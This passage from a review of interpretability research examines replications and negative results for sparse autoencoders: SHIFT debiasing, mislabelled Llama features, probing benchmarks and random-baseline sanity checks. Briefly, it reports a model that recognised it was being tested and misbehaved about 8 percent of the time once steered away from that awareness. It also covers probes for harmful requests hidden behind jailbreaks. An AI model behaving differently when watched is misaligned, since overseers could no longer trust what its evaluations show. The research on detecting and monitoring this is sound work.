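Minder and colleagues still regard crosscoders as powerful tools, and their improved version found interpretable features for things like false statements by the user. They tested only small models, and they cannot tell a concept the chat model has newly learned from an old one it now uses in different situations. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also reported, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that features exclusive to one model tended to be polysemantic and hard to interpret. Nanda, who had worked on the replication, supervised the paper that corrected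 it.

*Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-wise Model Diffing* describes a more varied test of a related Anthropic method, which tracks how features change as a model learns a hidden bad behaviour. The replication used a much smaller model, different data and crosscoders instead of ordinary autoencoders, and the key results held. Changing all of these together makes a success more convincing, because a flaw in one set-up would be less likely to produce the same result in another. If the replication had failed, though, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

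### What gendered words can explain

A replication can reproduce a result and still change how it should be interpreted. In their 2024 paper on sparse feature circuits, Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the features a classifier relies on and switches off those that should be irrelevant to the task. They tested it on a linear probe trained to tell nurses from professors in short biographies. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data but not in the test data. The probe scored 63 percent on the test data before SHIFT and 88.5 percent after the researchers switched off 55 features, compared with 93 percent for a probe trained on unbiased data.

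*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a 2025 forum post, tests whether the de-biasing required much understanding of the model. Ten of the 55 features belong to an autoencoder for the embeddings, the model's representation of each token before any layer has processed it. The table compares switching off different sets of features with deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies. "Worst group" is the probe's accuracy on the combination of gender and profession where it was lowest.

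| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features off | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 embedding features off | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other features off | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 off, then further training | 93% | not given |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The ten embedding features alone were nearly enough. The other features raised average accuracy almost as much, so the results for the worst group best support the claim that SHIFT relies on token-level features.

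The comparison with word deletion also depends on which layer the probe reads. Marks and colleagues put their probe on layer 4, where deletion scored 86.5 percent and SHIFT with further training scored 93 percent. Deletion matched SHIFT only when the critics moved the probe to layer 1, and they give no SHIFT result for that layer. The task is still a weak test of autoencoders, because it requires almost none of the model's computation. On another model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7 percent after deletion.

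The critics say their results show that this dataset is too easy to judge SHIFT by, not that SHIFT is a bad method. They had the results for months before posting them with a set of separate notebooks, and a formal paper might never have appeared.

Samuel Marks has since acknowledged in a forum discussion that the task was easier than he had expected, and that he is therefore less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. He still thinks the argument for the method holds, because SHIFT can remove a known bias without labelled examples of the unwanted concept. A commenter on the critics' post noted another possible advantage, which is that SHIFT can expose a bias nobody had noticed, while deleting words requires knowing about the bias beforehand. But the commenter also suggested that SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it might fail in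 the same cases as deletion.

### Coffee and coffins

The January 2026 paper by Ronge and colleagues attempts a broader replication of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They used a public set of 32 autoencoders, one for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features each. A language model had already labelled the features.

They first looked for a feature that worked as well as the Golden Gate Bridge one, and chose a coffee feature in layer 18. It fired on coffee words in English and in German and Japanese translations of the same text, but missed some specialist terms such as "portafilter". They also wrote sentences for each level of Anthropic's 0-to-3 relevance scale, and the feature fired more strongly at each higher level. Raising the feature's activation changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and lowering it changed a description of "100% Arabica coffee" to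 one of a "100% natural" product.

Anthropic's basic results therefore reappeared in another model. But other features did not match their labels.

| Label (layer) | What the feature fired on | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee and related terms (18) | Coffee words in three languages | Raised: coffee replaced a margarita |
| Regret, mourning and sadness (17) | Words such as "grief" and "sorrow" | Raised: cheerful openings led to sad stories |
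| References to coffee (29) | The token "coff", including in "coffin" | Lowered: "casket" and similar words replaced "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts (18) | "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" | Affected other words with "mor" too |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences (18) | "Exposure", including in photography | Lowered: "exposure" vanished from a text about cameras |

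In the last three rows, activity and steering are consistent, and only the label is wrong. "Words containing *coff*" would have described the second coffee feature quite well. Ronge and colleagues argue that such features still undermine the broader claim, since the aim was to find human concepts, not strings of letters. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the features are uninterpretable. The coffin example comes from near the end of the model, whereas Anthropic chose a middle layer because it expected more abstract features there. The Morocco feature is a better counterexample because it comes from the same layer as the successful coffee feature.

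Some of the mismatches were more extreme. A feature with a label about climate change fired on more than 96 percent of all tokens. Another, labeled as representing drinks such as wine and coffee, fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone.

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels could tell similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features with "coffee" in their labels, and for each one they chose ten words that should suit it best. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists, where about one would be expected by chance. This suggests the labels distinguish the features poorly, though five lists of ten words is a small sample.

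Steering was sensitive to the layer and the coefficient. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and have little effect in late ones. Steering with a feature for coffee and health made the model name coffee as its favourite drink at a coefficient of 5 but tea at 6. At 8, the grammar began to break down. With a tennis feature, the sport the model named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis at 2.

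The soccer answer is weak evidence against steering. Ronge and colleagues sampled with a single fixed seed, and at a low coefficient even a small change in the probabilities could have led to a different sport. Steering with a few random directions of the same size would have shown whether the sport also changes without a tennis feature. The coefficients are also hard to compare with Anthropic's, which are multiples of the feature's maximum. The main text says they multiply the feature's existing output, while the appendix says they multiply its direction. Either way, a coefficient of 5 may be a much weaker intervention than in Anthropic's paper.

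### What a counterexample can refute

Ronge and colleagues state that they did not have the resources to be "properly representative" and that they present examples to warn against hasty generalisation. The examples are enough to support that warning, because a single feature that fires on coffins refutes the claim that a label is always reliable. Anyone planning to use a feature therefore has a good reason to test it first. The examples do not refute the claim that many features are interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues had already written that not all of their features were.

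The examples also do not show how often labels fail, just as a gallery of showcase features does not show how often labels succeed. The 32 autoencoders have about 1.05 million features in total, so even if only one label in 10,000 were badly wrong, there would be about 105 bad labels to choose from.

Ronge and colleagues write that it was easy to find examples that undermine the goals of interpretability research, but they do not report how many features they looked at, so readers cannot judge this claim. Their conclusion that current methods "often" fall short is a claim about prevalence based on selected cases, which is what they object to in the presentation of Anthropic's work.

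One of their checks covered every feature with "coffee" in its label, more than 150 across all layers. Each fired on at least one token in a list of coffee terms. But this test is so easy to pass that it doesn't measure how good the labels are, since the coffin feature also passes it.

They also argue that even a few easily found failures are concerning for safety-critical uses. This is true if someone relies on labels without checking them. If researchers test each feature before using it, the failure rate matters much more than the existence of a few failures, because it determines how many features they must discard and how many errors their tests will miss.

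### Replicating on a different model

Experiments on Llama are a reasonable test of Anthropic's general claim that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models, but they cannot show that Claude 3 Sonnet lacks a Golden Gate Bridge feature. The successful coffee feature supports the general claim, at least in the modest sense that some features are interpretable.

Because the coffee and sadness features worked, broken code or an unusable set of autoencoders cannot explain all the mismatches. Feature quality evidently varies a lot within this collection. It may vary less in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which has about a thousand times as many features as each Llama dictionary and was labeled by a different process. It could also vary more, since Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries.

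Researchers can narrow down such explanations by changing one thing at a time, as Minder and colleagues did with the crosscoder's training loss. A similar test for Llama would be to train a much larger dictionary on layer 18, label its features in the same way, and compare random samples of features from the two dictionaries. If wrong labels were just as common in the larger one, dictionary size could no longer explain why the Llama features looked worse than Anthropic's.

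## What did the negative results show, and what did they change?

Besides steering, researchers hoped to use sparse autoencoder features for probing, which means training a classifier on a model's activations to detect something in the text, such as whether a user intends harm. In early 2025, two teams reported that ordinary linear probes did this better than the features. Both teams had hoped the features would do better, so they had little reason to understate their performance. One of the teams, at Google DeepMind, then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

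### An optimistic post and its correction

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) overturned their own earlier results, which came from a two-week research sprint and were posted on the Alignment Forum. The earlier study covered more than 60 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising spam. On each task, the team compared a probe that used sparse autoencoder features with the best of five standard methods. The feature probes did better in 27 percent of the comparisons, and in 35 percent of those with fewer than 34 training examples. The team also flipped some training labels to imitate careless labelling. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the feature probes beat logistic regression on about 40 percent of the tasks, and with more flipped, on over 60 percent. The team concluded that feature probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

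The post openly reported that the features lost or tied most of the time. Its comparison even favoured the standard methods, because the best of the five was picked after the test scores were known. But a win rate is a poor measure of usefulness. If two methods are equally good on every task, each will win about half of the comparisons by luck, yet a person will do no better with both than with one.

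Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether features help someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and reported its test score. They did this once with feature probes among the options and once without. They scored the probes the same way Aizi had scored his Othello features, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

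They used 113 datasets this time. The tasks included telling whether a headline had been on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another and whether an athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the team repeated the most important ones on Llama 3.1 8B. To choose features for a task, they compared how active each feature was, on average, in the positive and the negative training examples:

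$$D_i = \left| \text{average of } f_i \text{ over positives} - \text{average of } f_i \text{ over negatives} \right|$$

They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference and trained a logistic regression on them. The five competing methods, which used the raw activations, were logistic regression (the usual linear probe), regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

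With plenty of balanced data, a feature probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding feature probes to the options made the average test score slightly worse. The team had expected this, because an autoencoder loses some information in the activations. They hoped features would help where a normal probe has trouble learning the right thing, and tested four such conditions.

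| Condition | How the team created it | Rival method | Result for features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best of five | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | Best of five | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of training labels flipped | Logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Unfamiliar text | Eight datasets with changes such as translation | Logistic regression | Often worse |

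The result for wrong labels is the most surprising, since the features had done best there in the earlier post. Stronger baselines can't easily explain the change, because both versions used logistic regression as the baseline. But the team had switched from a dictionary with a million features to one with 16,000 and had nearly doubled the number of datasets. The early advantage may have been luck, or it may have depended on the larger dictionary.

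The rest of the correction looks solid. Kantamneni and colleagues chose which dictionaries to use partly by their test scores under normal conditions, which would, if anything, have favored the features. They also tested eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no significant improvement in the newer ones.

In one of the team's failures, a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" recognised texts that mention living rooms almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the team translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature worked in several languages, but evidently one cannot assume that other features will.

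### Gains that disappeared with better baselines

In a post accompanying the paper, the team says that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising, but their advantage disappeared when the team tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare them with.

The clearest case is a 2024 Anthropic study, which found that feature probes did slightly better than ordinary ones. It used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they copied Anthropic's approach, feature probes beat ordinary ones on 19.6 percent of datasets, up from 2.2 percent. But the ordinary probes in this comparison still used only the last token. Anthropic's ordinary probes had used the whole text, but they took the maximum of each number in the activations separately, which works badly because the individual numbers usually have no clear meaning.

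Kantamneni and colleagues then built an ordinary probe that learns which tokens matter. If $x_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, the probe's output is

$$\text{output} = \sum_t w_t \, (x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Training finds both $v$, the direction to look for, and $q$, which sets each token's weight. Adding this probe to the options lowered the features' win rate to 8.7 percent.

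The three percentages come from a small number of datasets. The paper mentions a sample of 60, but 2.2, 19.6 and 8.7 percent fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, and no other total up to 60 fits all three. If the total was 46, the better baseline changed the outcome on only five datasets. That is enough to show that the comparison depended on the baseline, but not to measure precisely how much.

Features also seemed useful for finding mistakes in datasets. In CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the team found a feature that fired on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the official labels did look mislabelled. Three large language models voted on 1,000 CoLA sentences and disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. The team later found that ordinary logistic regression flagged many of the same errors. In another dataset, a punctuation feature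 revealed that ChatGPT's texts tended to end with a full stop and human texts with a space. Logistic regression could have revealed this too, since it responded most strongly to punctuation when the team ran it on other text.

The single feature reproduced fewer of the errors in CoLA's labels, which can be useful, but it was no more accurate overall at identifying grammatical sentences. On the sentences with wrong labels, it was right more often than either logistic regression or a probe with 128 features. However, a probe that learned the official labels perfectly would get all of these sentences wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right. All the methods had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were right.

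Kantamneni and colleagues remark that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on practical uses of sparse autoencoders, and they knew of only two. In one, features were worse than neurons at separating geographic facts, and in the other they were worse than simpler methods at making a model forget knowledge about biological weapons. The paper also lists only three positive results on practical tasks, each from a single example, so negative results seem to have been scarce mainly because few tests had been run, rather than because researchers left failures unpublished.

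### Detecting harmful intent under new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar result in one of the team's informal updates. They wanted to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, even when the user had added a jailbreak, which is text designed to bypass a model's safety training. Since people keep inventing jailbreaks, such a detector has to work on ones that weren't in its training data. The team thought features would help, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental quirks of that data.

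The dataset had 4,046 requests for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for a test on unfamiliar data. Training used four jailbreaks, including a role-play and a string of seemingly random characters. The test requests came from different collections and used two other jailbreaks. The team also made harmless requests that looked harmful, so a probe that only recognised alarming words would have failed. In training, some of these requests asked only how many words a harmful text contained. In the test, they asked the model to repeat such a text in capitals or to find synonyms for its key words.

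The linear probe was nearly perfect, scoring 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Single-feature probes were much worse and could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, a probe could fit the training data and also worked on new requests of the same kind, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

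The researchers suspected that training their dictionaries on ordinary text, rather than on the model's conversations, had hurt the results. Before reporting that the method lost, they gave it a fairer test by training new dictionaries on chats and finetuning the old ones. The two approaches worked about equally well. According to the post's summary, finetuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

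The post's full account is milder than its summary. It reports that probes with five or more features "largely" closed the gap, and that the best single feature from a finetuned dictionary sometimes came close to the linear probe. But whether two scores are close depends on the purpose. A probe with a score of 0.95 ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in one pair out of 20, compared with one in 1,000 for a probe with a score of 0.999.

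Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations. The probes' score dropped by less than 0.003 on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data it dropped by 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 with a finetuned one. So the reconstruction was missing some of the information a detector needs to catch new jailbreaks.

The autoencoder's one positive result was in cleaning up the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for telling harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have done well without learning anything about harm. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. If they had remained, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar data. Smith and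 colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder therefore contributed to the probe's success, but add that simpler methods would plausibly have found the same problems, given more time.

### What laboratories did next

This experiment was one of several reasons the DeepMind team changed course. Smith and colleagues also cite Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, the failed attempt to remove knowledge about biological weapons, and the steering results from AxBench. Features also had known defects, such as poor sensitivity, and the successes seemed to involve rather contrived tasks. The team argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. It speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but it also wrote that they were not useless, that other researchers should continue to work on them, and that the team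 might return to them.

Google DeepMind's later post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a broader change. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now starts from a practical problem in AI safety. Researchers pick a task where they can measure success, try the simplest methods first, and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

The post uses the team's own work on sparse autoencoders as a warning. For much of 2024, the team judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The designs improved by this measure, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what a somewhat smaller error would allow people to do. The team thinks it would have learned more, and sooner, from testing them on practical tasks.

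One of the post's examples comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests. The model had become good at noticing when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from this awareness, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The steering direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from features. This is one case, and DeepMind chose it because it supports the new approach. But Anthropic had worked on features more than almost anyone, so inexperience is unlikely to explain why features did no better.

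Anthropic has kept using sparse autoencoders, and in a June 2026 update called them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Its researchers typically find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important features active in it, and use those features to monitor other conversations or trace the causes of the behaviour. The update describes two practical problems with this. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern grammar or exact wording rather than safety.

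To address this, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In the update's example, a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the top averaged feature was related to incorrect answers, while the usual features were about digits and arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn in 77 percent of cases. But when it had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with the averaged features and 95 percent with the usual ones. The comparison included only sparse autoencoders, so it cannot show whether either type is better than, say, asking a language model to read the conversation.

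The two companies disagree less than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal. When researchers already know what they want to find, it recommends building a dataset for it instead. Anthropic's routine also begins with discovery, but then uses the features as probes, and the negative results are most relevant to that second step.

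### Did the results count against the right thing?

Samuel Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, objected to how the DeepMind team interpreted its results. He argued with Neel Nanda and others about this on X and later copied the exchange into the comments under the post. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data if they depend on only a few concepts. That hypothesis might be false even if a sparse autoencoder had found all of the model's concepts perfectly.

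An invented example supports him. Suppose a dictionary is perfect, and harmful intent is the sum of 100 independent concepts that all matter equally. A probe limited to 20 features can use only a fifth of the relevant variation, so its correlation with harmful intent is at most $\sqrt{20/100}$, or about 0.45. A linear probe on the activations can use all 100 concepts, so it would do much better than the feature probe even though every feature is sound.

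But this argument doesn't apply to the test with reconstructed activations. Those probes had no limit on the number of features, and a perfect autoencoder would have lost no information, so the drop of 0.048 on unfamiliar data shows a defect in these particular dictionaries. Marks accepts that poor reconstruction is a good reason to think less of sparse autoencoders.

Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and the known defects, and that detecting harmful intent matters in practice whatever the reason for the failure. He would have been content if the features had come close to the linear probe. He took a large gap to mean that the features didn't capture the right concepts, either because the autoencoders were bad or because harmful intent isn't a single concept for the model. Arthur Conmy, also on the team, agreed with much of what Marks wrote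 but thought that sparse autoencoders had produced too little for the effort the field had put in.

Another commenter suggested that the model's concept might differ slightly from the dataset's. A feature that matched the model's concept exactly would then get some of the dataset's labels wrong, while a linear probe could learn whatever definition the labels implied. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test for researchers who want to understand the model, though a company that needs to catch harmful requests would still care about the original test.

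Marks also thought that researchers had chosen their tasks badly. He thought a fairer test would let people decide which features a probe may rely on, as in SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of their tasks, using OpenAI's o1 to judge the labels of eight features. Keeping only the feature that o1 judged most relevant improved the score on unfamiliar text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight features. These gains were much smaller than the drop in the probes' scores on unfamiliar text, but three tasks are too few to settle whether the approach works.

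Marks's complaint was partly that researchers had drawn too narrow a conclusion. He wrote that when methods unrelated to interpretability win, people should usually become more sceptical of interpretability as a whole. He also agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to change their mind.

The number of independent tests is also smaller than it looks. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets are good evidence, but only about probing. Counting generously, the DeepMind team cited failures on four kinds of task: detecting harmful intent, probing under other difficult conditions, removing knowledge and steering. If sparse autoencoders beat simple methods on one practical task in five, they would still fail on all of four randomly chosen tasks about 41 percent of the time ($0.8^4$). The failures rule out the possibility that sparse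 autoencoders help with almost every task, as some people had hoped, but they could still help occasionally.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both probing studies, and both studies relied mainly on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and on dictionaries from DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. A commenter on Kantamneni and colleagues' work pointed out that using the same layer for every task could hurt the features more than the baselines, since some concepts may be easier to find in other layers. One of the researchers agreed in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference. The replication on Llama makes it less likely that one bad set of dictionaries explains all the negative results.

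### Claims that interpretability had been solved

Technical corrections have little effect on claims that never depended on the details, such as the venture capitalists' claim that the black-box problem had been resolved. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, a letter to an inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, contains this claim and also promotes open-source AI. According to a commenter on *EIS XIII*, a letter to President Biden contained the same claim, and its signatories included Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack.

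The commenter adds that Carmack later said he hadn't proofread the letter, and that he and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz both admitted the claim was false. Most people who come across the letters will probably never see those admissions. The letters are addressed to governments, while the commenter's source for the correction is a social media post.

Someone in the same discussion suggested that researchers write more defensively so that their statements are harder to misuse, but acknowledged that this could take a lot of effort and might not be worth it. Changing "produce interpretable features" to "produce some interpretable features" would take no effort, but it probably wouldn't have stopped these letters. No paper on sparse autoencoders had claimed to solve interpretability, so most of the blame belongs to the people who wrote and signed the letters. Researchers are still responsible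 for broad sentences in their own papers, which mislead readers who are trying to get things right.

Another forum critic sees sparse autoencoders as the latest case of a longer pattern. In the critic's account, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that seem to have influenced a network), studies of single neurons and sparse autoencoders each became popular, then stalled when later work found serious problems. The critic blames the lack of an agreed measure of whether someone has understood a network, whereas other machine learning researchers can check their ideas against benchmarks. As a warning, the critic mentions a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to an old computer chip that engineers already understood. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip works.

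The explanation seems reasonable, but the critic selected the three methods that the pattern is based on, and admits that the description is perhaps a bit harsh. Linear probes are a counterexample if they count as interpretability, because they did better in the DeepMind experiment than the team expected. The problem with sparse autoencoders was more that people expected the features to be useful for more than they were than that the features were illusory.

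One respondent proposed testing methods on networks whose workings are known in advance. The critic liked the idea but pointed out that researchers can't be sure what a normally trained network has learned, and that a network forced to work in a particular way may no longer resemble a normal one.

### Do later papers mention the corrections?

Kantamneni and colleagues made their correction prominent by putting it at the top of the old post and changing the title. They also turned their experiments into *sae_probes*, a software package that lets others run the same tests on new autoencoders.

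Specialists quickly noticed the negative results. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, which appeared in April 2025, cites both of them. It calls the evidence on combining autoencoders with probes "mixed", then compares the methods again. "Mixed" is fair, since Anthropic's earlier study had been positive.

Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in sparse autoencoders, cites both results in an article about detecting personal data for the Japanese firm Rakuten. The company argues that such studies may underestimate the method because they mostly use good labels and test data that resembles the training data. That description hardly fits either study, since Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately flipped up to half of the labels, and Smith and colleagues tested their probes on new jailbreaks from different collections.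 Goodfire's general point, that results on tidy datasets may not carry over to real applications, is reasonable.

These examples come from people who work on probing and would be expected to know the literature, so they are weak evidence of how far the corrections have spread. Researchers may also cite a corrected paper but still describe the earlier result. Smith and colleagues write that Kantamneni and colleagues found an advantage for features when many labels are wrong, and possibly when data is scarce. Two of the DeepMind researchers had worked on both projects, yet this summary matches the original forum post much better than the paper, which reports no meaningful improvement in either case.

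## Do average scores remove the problem of selection?

An average over randomly drawn features is hard to cherry-pick, so Templeton and colleagues' comparison of random features with random neurons is better evidence about their dictionaries than the Golden Gate Bridge feature is. But a high average means little unless meaningless features would get a lower one. Several teams have checked this with random controls, and the results depend heavily on what they randomized.

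### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. They used Pythia, a series of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they randomized every weight but kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest, and in a third they used the models' published weights from before training. They then scored 100 random features from each autoencoder, mostly with the fuzzing test.

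In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the trained model but gave it a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. This control scored near chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores to everything.

This control suggests an explanation. A network with random weights knows nothing about coffee, but the word "coffee" still enters it as the same vector every time, and the random layers transform that vector in much the same way. An autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "coffee", a language model will label it correctly, and the label will predict where it fires. Heap and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open, but they did find that features from random networks tend to be tied to single tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's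 activation that falls on token $t$ in its top texts, the spread over tokens is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and about 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise. The dictionaries therefore differed in a way that the interpretability score did not reflect.

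Heap and colleagues conclude that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, and that the usual scores are useful but insufficient. They add that a random network performs a simple computation, which the autoencoder may be describing correctly. In the smaller models, the trained networks scored visibly higher than the random ones, as Bricken and colleagues had found for a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, but they expect board games to differ from language.

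So the score seems to measure what it was designed to measure, and a feature for the word "coffee" should score highly in either kind of network. But a high average is not evidence that the features reflect something the model learned.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and built three baselines by keeping part of the autoencoder at or near random values and training the rest as usual. With a *frozen decoder*, each feature has a fixed random direction, and the encoder learns when to use it. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what a feature responds to stay random, and training adjusts only the feature's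 threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on several tests. For probing, they picked features by the same rule as Kantamneni and colleagues and measured the classifier's accuracy. For causal editing, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. The score averages how often the intended answer changes and how often the other answers stay the same. The table gives the results for the middle of Gemma 2 2B with one common autoencoder design.

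| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 in probing but only 0.55 in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 in editing and 0.66 in probing. No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every test, and picking the best of several noisy scores for each test favours the baselines. They also report the full results, which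 cover two models, three layers and two autoencoder designs. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

The baselines still did surprisingly well. Guessing would score 0.5 in probing, and the frozen decoder beat that by 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' performance partly to the size of the dictionary. The probing score is an average over tasks, but selection still happens within each task, because the test uses labelled examples to pick the best of 73,728 features. If the accuracies of meaningless features were spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 73,728 would reach about 0.67.

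The editing result is harder to interpret. On Llama 3 8B and on a later layer of Gemma, trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. One Llama baseline explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 in editing. Because this failed baseline scored only slightly below the trained autoencoders, similar scores on those layers are mainly evidence that the editing test is insensitive there.

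The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted range of any feature's starting direction. They infer that good scores don't require close alignment with the model's concepts, which seems right. However, a feature can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any concept at right angles to that direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So this baseline can learn a lot about a concept, and its encoder can learn without any restriction.

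### Breaking a finished autoencoder

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. He took a trained autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and made two damaged copies, neither of which he trained further. In one he shuffled the decoder, so that each feature fired on the same texts as before but added some other feature's direction to the reconstruction. In the other he used random weights and tuned a single threshold until about as many features fired per token as in the original (124.5 against 124.7).

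| Test | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Probing, small set of tasks | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113 tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The last two tests come from the research that introduced SHIFT. Spurious correlation removal scores SHIFT itself, with features chosen automatically. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off a few features damages recognition of one class but not of others.

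The first three tests could not detect the shuffled decoder, because they use only information about when features fire and not the features' directions. The autoencoder with random weights scored lower than the intact one on all six tests. In targeted probe perturbation, though, the intact autoencoder scored only 0.046, with a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, and neither the shuffled nor the random autoencoder's drop is significant by an ordinary t-test. The random autoencoder also scored 0.744 in probing, which Chanin warns is high enough that a casual user might take it for a weak but meaningful dictionary.

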